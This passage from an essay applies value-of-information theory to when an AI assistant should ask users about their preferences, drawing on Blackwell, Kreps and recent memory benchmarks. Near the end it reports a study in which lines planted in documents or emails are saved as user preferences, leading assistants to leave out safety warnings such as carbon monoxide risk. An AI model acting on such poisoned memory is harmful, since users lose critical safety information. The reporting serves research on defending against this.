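0.32t > 0.20(1 − t)

This holds when t is above 0.20/0.52, or about 38%. The comparison requires trips and meals to be on a common scale, just as averaging over different users requires a common scale for those users.

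The assistant can often make this choice with a rough estimate of t. An error matters only if the estimate and the true value are on opposite sides of 38%, and the loss per task is then at most 0.52 times the error. If the estimate is off by ten percentage points, the assistant loses at most 0.052 per task.

The assistant can also postpone a question until it needs the answer. Suppose the need will arise with probability p, and the assistant would then ask. Asking now has a certain cost, while waiting has a cost only if the need arises, so

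ask now if c_now < p · c_later

If asking now and asking later have the same cost, waiting is better unless the assistant is certain to need the answer. Asking now makes sense when the user is already answering something else. With the interruption costs used earlier, adding a question to a message costs 0.01 and asking it separately later costs 0.05, so the assistant should add it if p, the probability of needing the answer, is above 20%.

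Sometimes the user won't be available later. If a connection is cancelled while the user is in the air, the assistant has to guess, and the expected loss from guessing replaces c_later. With an expected loss of 0.32 and a cost of 0.05 for asking now, the assistant should ask before departure if p is above about 16%.

An assistant can postpone a question until the first relevant task arrives, but it must then count all the later uses of the answer. Otherwise it will postpone the seat question again on every flight.

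### Why no ranking of questions suits every task

A designer who doesn't know the future tasks can sometimes still rank two questions in a way that holds for all of them. The statistician David Blackwell proved in 1951 that one question is worth at least as much as another in every decision scenario exactly when it is at least as informative. By this he meant that we could produce the second question's answers by adding random errors to the first's, without knowing anything more about the user.

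For example, if an answer about price and time is right 90% of the time and is reversed at random in a quarter of cases, the result is right 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of the time. A question with 90% accuracy is therefore at least as good as one with 70% accuracy for every task, because an assistant with the more accurate answer could always add the errors itself. For the flights, the two questions are worth 0.252 and 0.116. Under the theorem, if adding random errors to one question's answers can't reproduce the other's, then the other question is worth more for some task.

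Most pairs of questions fail this test in both directions, even when they concern the same preference. Suppose again that the user is price-minded with probability 0.6. Half of price-minded users say yes to "Do you always take the cheapest option?", and no time-minded users do. Half of time-minded users say yes to "Do you always take the fastest option?", and no price-minded users do.

Another example, besides the two flights, is a choice between an overnight bus and a train. The bus is worth 1 to a price-minded user and 0 to a time-minded one, while the train is worth 0.8 to both.

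| Question | EVOI for the flights | EVOI for bus or train | Information gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the cheapest? | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Always the fastest? | 0.16 | 0 | 0.32 |

Without an answer, the assistant books flight A or the train. It should switch to the bus only if it is at least 80% sure that the user is price-minded. A "yes" to the question about the cheapest option makes the assistant certain of this, but a "no" to the question about the fastest option raises the probability only to 75%. The question about the fastest option is better overall only if flights make up more than 75% of these tasks.

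### Measures that leave the tasks out

Information gain, the expected reduction in the entropy of the assistant's belief, ranks the question about the fastest option higher whatever the tasks are. This ranking is right for the flights but wrong for the bus and train, where that question has no value. Blackwell's theorem implies that any method that ranks all questions without considering the tasks must make such mistakes.

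Payró and Piermont (2024), in *Modeling the Modeler*, take a more general approach. They consider an analyst who wants to learn a person's utility function by offering choices and observing what the person picks. Each answer leaves a set W of utility functions that could have produced it. The analyst gives each set a value τ(W), which expresses how useful it is to learn that the person's utility function lies in W. The *expected identification value* of an experiment is then

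Σ_W μ(W) · τ(W)

where μ(W) is the prior probability of W, and the sum covers the sets that the possible answers would leave.

They prove that an analyst ranks experiments in this way if and only if the ranking satisfies four axioms:

- *Expected utility*: the analyst values a random choice between experiments by its average value.
- *Monotonicity*: a more detailed observation of the same choice is never worse.
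- *Structural invariance*: two experiments that can lead to the same sets of utility functions have the same value, even if they offer different options.
- *Identification separability*: the value of what an answer reveals doesn't depend on what a different answer would have revealed.

The last axiom rules out the most cautious method that Wang and Boutilier compared, in which a question's value depends only on its less helpful answer. Under that method, a very useful "yes" adds nothing to the question's value if a "no" would be useless.

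Structural invariance is reasonable if people have fixed preferences and report them accurately. It is harder to accept after the experiment by Lenert and colleagues, in which two search procedures gave different average utilities.

The axioms don't determine τ, and Payró and Piermont let the choice depend on the analyst's goals. If τ(W) is −log μ(W), the formula gives the information gain. This special case needs stronger axioms, including one that requires a preference for questions whose answers are about equally likely. An even split always rules out half the possibilities, whereas a split of 75 to 25 usually rules out a quarter and occasionally three quarters. Payró and Piermont acknowledge that preferring the even split involves an attitude to risk that they can't justify on normative grounds alone.

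For an assistant, the natural choice is

τ(W) = Σ_k n_k · [MEU_k(P_W) − MEU_k(P)]

where P_W is the assistant's belief after it learns that the user's utility function lies in W. With error-free answers, the expected identification value is then the same as the sum of EVOIs over the later tasks. The theory therefore supports the form of that calculation but can't replace the task distribution, because the designer needs the distribution to choose τ.

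A designer could instead choose the question that does best under its least favourable task distribution. If trips could make up any share of the tasks from 0 to 100%, this rule does not help, because both questions have a worst-case value of zero. The travel question is worth nothing to someone who never travels, and the diet question is worth nothing to someone who never orders meals. Under minimax regret, the designer chooses the question with the smallest maximum loss relative to the best alternative. This is the travel question, which loses at most 0.20 per task, compared with 0.32 for the diet question.

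The assistant can get a better guarantee by choosing its question at random. If it asks about travel with probability 0.385 and about diet otherwise, the expected value is about 0.123 per task, regardless of the share of trips. A designer who serves many users can rely on this figure because the average over them will be close to it, but it does little for a frequent traveller who gets the diet question. Choosing at random also loses value unnecessarily if the designer knows anything about the users. When half of all tasks are trips, for example, always asking about travel is worth 0.16 per task.

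### Estimating the tasks from past use

Wang and colleagues estimate the task distribution from the user's history. A language model reads the history and weights each of 16 kinds of task, such as booking flights or reserving restaurants. The program turns the weights into probabilities and multiplies them by the number of tasks remaining. It estimates the value of a missing preference by comparing how well the assistant completes sample tasks with and without it. The program then subtracts the cost of asking, which includes a penalty for disclosing sensitive information, and decides whether to ask now, defer the question or skip it.

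The method was tested on simulated users whose preferences and utilities were known exactly. Of the missing preferences that were worth learning over 20 tasks and feasible to ask about, 34.4% were too minor to justify a question for any single task. An assistant that considered only the current task still learned 5.1% of these, because other answers sometimes made them more valuable. The new method learned 80.3%. Among users with such preferences, its net utility was 0.263 higher at 20 tasks, or about 0.013 per task if that figure is a total over all 20.

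Counting an answer's future uses doesn't justify asking about everything. In the same benchmark, asking about every unknown preference gave a lower net utility than never asking, and so did asking about the preferences a language model selected as most worth knowing.

Wang and colleagues fix the number of tasks in their experiment in advance, so the number remaining is always known. This part of the estimate is harder in practice because real users can leave at any time. If the chance of another task is 90% each time, the expected number of further tasks is nine, but at 80% it is only four. Overestimating this chance can therefore more than double the computed value of a question.

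The history can also mislead, because it contains only the tasks the user chose to give the assistant. If the assistant books two bad flights, the user may go back to booking their own. The assistant then estimates that trips are rare, so it doesn't ask about travel and never finds out what went wrong. Asking an occasional travel question would slightly lower expected utility under the current estimate, but it could break this cycle.

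### Tasks that nobody has foreseen

Nobody can assign a probability to a task they haven't thought of, so the formula can't account for it. Economists have studied a related problem, in which people value flexibility but can't list the situations where they would use it. In 1979, David Kreps analysed how people choose between sets of future options. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) illustrate his idea with someone who must decide today which menu they will order from in several months.

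A diner who knows what they will want gains nothing from a longer menu. If they prefer a menu with both fish and steak to a menu with either dish alone, they must be unsure of their future taste. Kreps showed that, under mild conditions, such a diner acts as if they valued a menu x by

V(x) = Σ_s max_{b in x} U(b, s)

Each s is a possible future taste, and U(b, s) is how good dish b would be for a diner with that taste. The diner doesn't have to predict why their taste might change, because a new diet, a cold or an event no one imagined matters only through its effect on what they want to eat.

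A weakness of the formula is that very different lists of tastes can explain the same choices. Dekel and colleagues give an example with three dishes and a diner who always prefers the longer menu. This preference could arise if, under each possible taste, the diner has a single favourite and is indifferent between the other two dishes, or if the diner ranks all three without ties under each taste.

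Dekel and colleagues solve this by letting menus include lotteries over dishes. For example, a menu might offer dish 1 and an even lottery between dishes 2 and 3. Adding an even lottery between dishes 1 and 2 doesn't change the menu's value under the tastes in the first explanation, but raises it from 4.5 to 5 under those in the second. They proved that choices between such menus reveal an essentially unique set of future tastes, provided that each taste follows expected utility. They leave open whether the diner really foresees these tastes or only acts as if they did.

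Even then, we can't tell from the choices how likely each taste is. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, shows that we can halve the probability of a taste, double its utilities and predict the same choices. A traveller who will pay up to $20 extra for a changeable ticket may see a 10% chance of saving $200 by changing it, or a 40% chance of saving $50. An assistant deciding whether to buy that ticket needs to know only the $20 figure. But if a change of plans later becomes certain, the assistant needs to know whether flexibility is now worth $200 or $50.

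Sadowski found that beliefs can be recovered if people also choose menus that depend on public information and that information changes their ranking of menus enough. In his example, a retailer must decide how much flexibility to keep in the size of an order. News about consumer confidence changes the probability of high demand from one third to two thirds. An observer can then work out the probabilities from the retailer's choices under both kinds of news, but could not do so if the news had no effect on demand.

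With this theory, an assistant can estimate how much a user values keeping options open from what the user pays for refundable fares. The theory can't identify which question to ask, because nobody knows which answer would help with a task nobody has imagined. It is more useful for deciding what to keep from the answers the assistant already has. Suppose a user says, "I can't sleep sitting up, so nothing overnight." An assistant that stores only "avoid overnight travel", without the reason, will reject a night train with beds that would suit this user.

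By Blackwell's theorem, a summary can't be worth more than the full answer, whatever the task, because the assistant could always produce the summary from the answer. This assumes the assistant uses the information well. Dekel and colleagues allow for people who prefer shorter menus because long ones are tempting or hard to analyse. A language model may likewise make worse use of a long record than of a short one.

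### Whether assistants reuse what they have learned

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, tested whether assistants remember how users want them to behave. Four simulated users each worked with an assistant for 99 sessions over four simulated months. Each user had 14 preferences, such as whether the assistant should confirm an action before taking it, and each preference had one setting for work and one for personal life. The users never stated these settings, so the assistant had to infer them from the users' reactions. Five of each user's settings changed during the study.

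The experiment compared a file of notes, which the assistant read in full, against three systems that retrieved a few stored passages at a time. The table shows averages over four language models. Choosing at random would have given the correct setting 45.2% of the time.

| Memory | Correct setting chosen | Correct for both work and personal life, where they differ | Correct both before and after a change |
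|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| Three retrieval systems | 49.9–50.0% | 19.9–22.2% | 10.8–15.0% |
| File of notes | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| Correct setting supplied | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

The last row shows that the models nearly always chose the correct setting when they had it in front of them. With the retrieval systems, a relevant preference reached the assistant in only 7 of the 334 cases the researchers checked, compared with 60 of 111 with the file. In two cases they examined closely, the systems had stored the preference but failed to retrieve it.

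These failures reduce the value of asking. Suppose the question about price and time, which costs 0.5, helps fully with today's booking, but the answer reaches the assistant only 54% of the time later, as with the file. Each later booking then adds 0.136 instead of 0.252, and it takes three bookings instead of two for the question's benefit to exceed its cost. At the retrieval systems' rate of 2%, it would take 48. An explicit answer about flights is probably easier to store and find than a preference inferred from someone's reactions, so these estimates likely understate the value of clarifying questions.

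Reusing an answer in the wrong place can be worse than forgetting it. The file helped assistants keep up with changes but made them worse at separating work from personal life. In a personal session, one user asked the assistant to handle one task at a time, and the assistant recorded this as a general rule. With three of the four models, it later applied the rule at work, where the user wanted several topics organised together. Li and colleagues found that the assistant made this kind of error, carrying one context's setting over to the other, in 26.9% of the pairs with different settings.

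*Remembered as Brief* (2026) examines a more dangerous case, in which a stored preference for short answers leads an assistant to leave out a warning. A user with an attached garage asks where to put a generator out of the rain, and the assistant replies "Under an eave or awning" without mentioning carbon monoxide. The preference may not be the user's own, because assistants can save a line from a document or email as if the user had said it. Two of the five models tested saved such a planted line every time and then left critical information out of most later answers. On questions that depended on the user's values, two models chose an option without explaining the trade-off in 80–95% of answers after a planted preference, compared with none when their memory was neutral.

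EVOI_k is then negative for some tasks. The assistant should therefore decide which tasks an answer applies to before adding up its value across them. *Jarvis* (2026) describes a voice assistant that keeps lasting preferences separate from the conditions of a single task. If a user says they usually spend forty dollars on snacks but can spend sixty tonight, the assistant saves the forty in the user's profile and keeps the sixty with tonight's order. An assistant that saved the sixty as a lasting preference could overspend by twenty dollars on every later order.
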